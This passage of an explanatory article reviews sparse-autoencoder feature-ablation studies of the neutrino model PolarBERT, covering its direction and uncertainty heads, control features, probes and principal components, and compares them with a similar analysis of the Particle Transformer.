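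The direction head's accuracy therefore hardly depends on the feature. The paper also calls the predicted direction itself essentially unchanged, but the average error is not sensitive enough to establish that. If a prediction is 10° off and an edit moves it by 1° in a random direction, it will often end up closer to the truth, and the average error rises by only about 0.025°. Reporting how far the predictions moved would show whether they were essentially unchanged.

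Feature 973, which had failed the selectivity tests, had a far larger effect. Removing it raised the error by 15.0° on bright clean events and 10.9° on dim clean ones, and its counterparts in the other autoencoders had similar effects. Raising its activation above the natural level also made the predictions worse. If the direction head used the feature as a measure of brightness, there would be no obvious reason for both removing it and raising it to do harm. The team calls it a "support" feature, meaning one that keeps the vector in a form the direction head can use.

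Even that description is tentative. Feature 973 fires on 40.6% of events, but the rules for choosing controls exclude features that fire on more than 30%, so no control fires as often. Removing any other feature that fires as often as 973 might do similar damage.

The team also searched for important features with a clearer meaning. They trained four more autoencoders to preserve the direction head's output, two of which also had to reconstruct the vector. Each had between 6 and 16 features whose removal affected the predicted direction, but none of these features qualified as a detector of any property on the team's list. The two that reconstructed the vector also had a bright-clean feature and, as before, removing it made no difference to the predicted direction.

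The team then trained an uncertainty head, a second small network that takes the same vector and predicts the error in the predicted direction. It outputs this error as the logarithm of 1 plus the error in degrees. The team left PolarBERT and the direction head unchanged.

| Removed | Change in direction error | Change in predicted log error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright-clean feature | +0.03° | +0.31 |
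| Auxiliary feature | 0.00° | −0.059 |
| 194 features lower in auxiliary events | −0.02° | +0.78 |
| 135 features higher in auxiliary events | −0.01° | −0.085 |

A change of 0.31 multiplies 1 plus the predicted error by about 1.36, so a prediction of 9° becomes 12.6°. This fits the label, because an event that no longer appears bright and clean should be harder to reconstruct. The effect was much larger than that of the control features and had the same sign in all four autoencoders, ranging from 0.19 to 0.61. Removing the auxiliary feature had the opposite effect, as expected, but the effects of removing its counterparts in two other autoencoders were below the study's minimum of 0.02.

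Physicists would expect an uncertainty estimate to depend on how bright and clean an event is, and the team treats this result as a positive control. It shows that removing the bright-clean feature can produce a measurable effect, which makes the lack of an effect on direction more convincing. A different label, such as "events that are easy to reconstruct", would predict the same change in uncertainty. The team also tested reconstruction error as a label, and no single feature passed.

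Whether a feature is used therefore depends on the output. A safety auditor who examined only PolarBERT's direction head would have concluded that the bright-clean feature was unused, which would have become false once someone attached the uncertainty head. Tiwari and colleagues found a similar split in a language model between its answers and the score of a probe for truth. Removing features that were closely aligned with the probe, but not among those the answers were most sensitive to, shifted the probe's score by 24%. Removing aligned features that the answers were also sensitive to changed more of the answers but shifted the score by only 5%.

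### How much of the model the labels explain

The uncertainty head helps select events whose direction the model predicts accurately. The median error in direction is 51.3° for all events, 20.2° for the brightest 20%, and about 3.2° for the 20% with the lowest predicted error. *Sparse autoencoders for a neutrino foundation model* (Ioannou-Nikolaides and Bonnet-Guerrini, 2026) calls the result an "interpretable and trustworthy" estimate of uncertainty.

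The named features account for only part of this performance. The team trained a classifier to separate events with large errors from those with small ones, using only the number of pulses, the total charge, the two auxiliary shares and one angle of the neutrino's direction. These variables include everything needed to define "bright" and "clean", but the classifier's AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.925 for the uncertainty head. Much of the uncertainty head's advantage must come from information that the labels don't describe.

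A linear probe on all 256 numbers also reached 0.925. Probes could partly recover the shape of an event's light pattern too, although no single feature qualified as a shape detector. Principal component analysis can also suggest properties nobody has named in advance, which is the advantage Peng and colleagues claim for autoencoders. The tenth component separated clean events from the others with an AUROC of 0.846, compared with 0.911 for the bright-clean feature. It did about as well as the auxiliary feature on auxiliary events, but it was less specific because it combined cleanness and noise in one direction.

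Some of the tests also need information that only a simulation supplies. The matched comparisons used the neutrino's true direction, and the uncertainty head learned from the true errors. Researchers can train the autoencoder without this information and calculate brightness and cleanness from real pulses. They could repeat the search on real events without matching on direction, but they would still have to show that an uncertainty head trained on simulations works on real ice and noise.

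In *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, Neeraj and Sarkar (2026) applied stricter tests to another physics model, a network that classifies the sprays of particles produced in simulated collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. A feature had to affect the network's output, match a known physical quantity and reappear when they retrained the autoencoder. Of 12,211 features, 7.5% passed the first test, compared with less than 0.4% for each of two controls, an untrained network and scrambled activity. No feature passed all three tests after correction for multiple testing.

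Most of the features that passed the first two tests failed the third, which required another autoencoder to have a feature with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the original. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues instead counted features as replicated if they responded to the same kinds of event. Neeraj and Sarkar's groups of features replicated better. In all nine autoencoders they tested this way, removing the features that best matched a spray's mass reduced accuracy by 4 to 9 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 1.7 for random groups of similar total strength. But at most 15% of the features in any of the replicated groups had a close match in another autoencoder's group for the same quantity.

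The four bright-clean directions may serve much the same function without being the same feature. Comparing them would be a simple test, and Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues have already published the four autoencoders.
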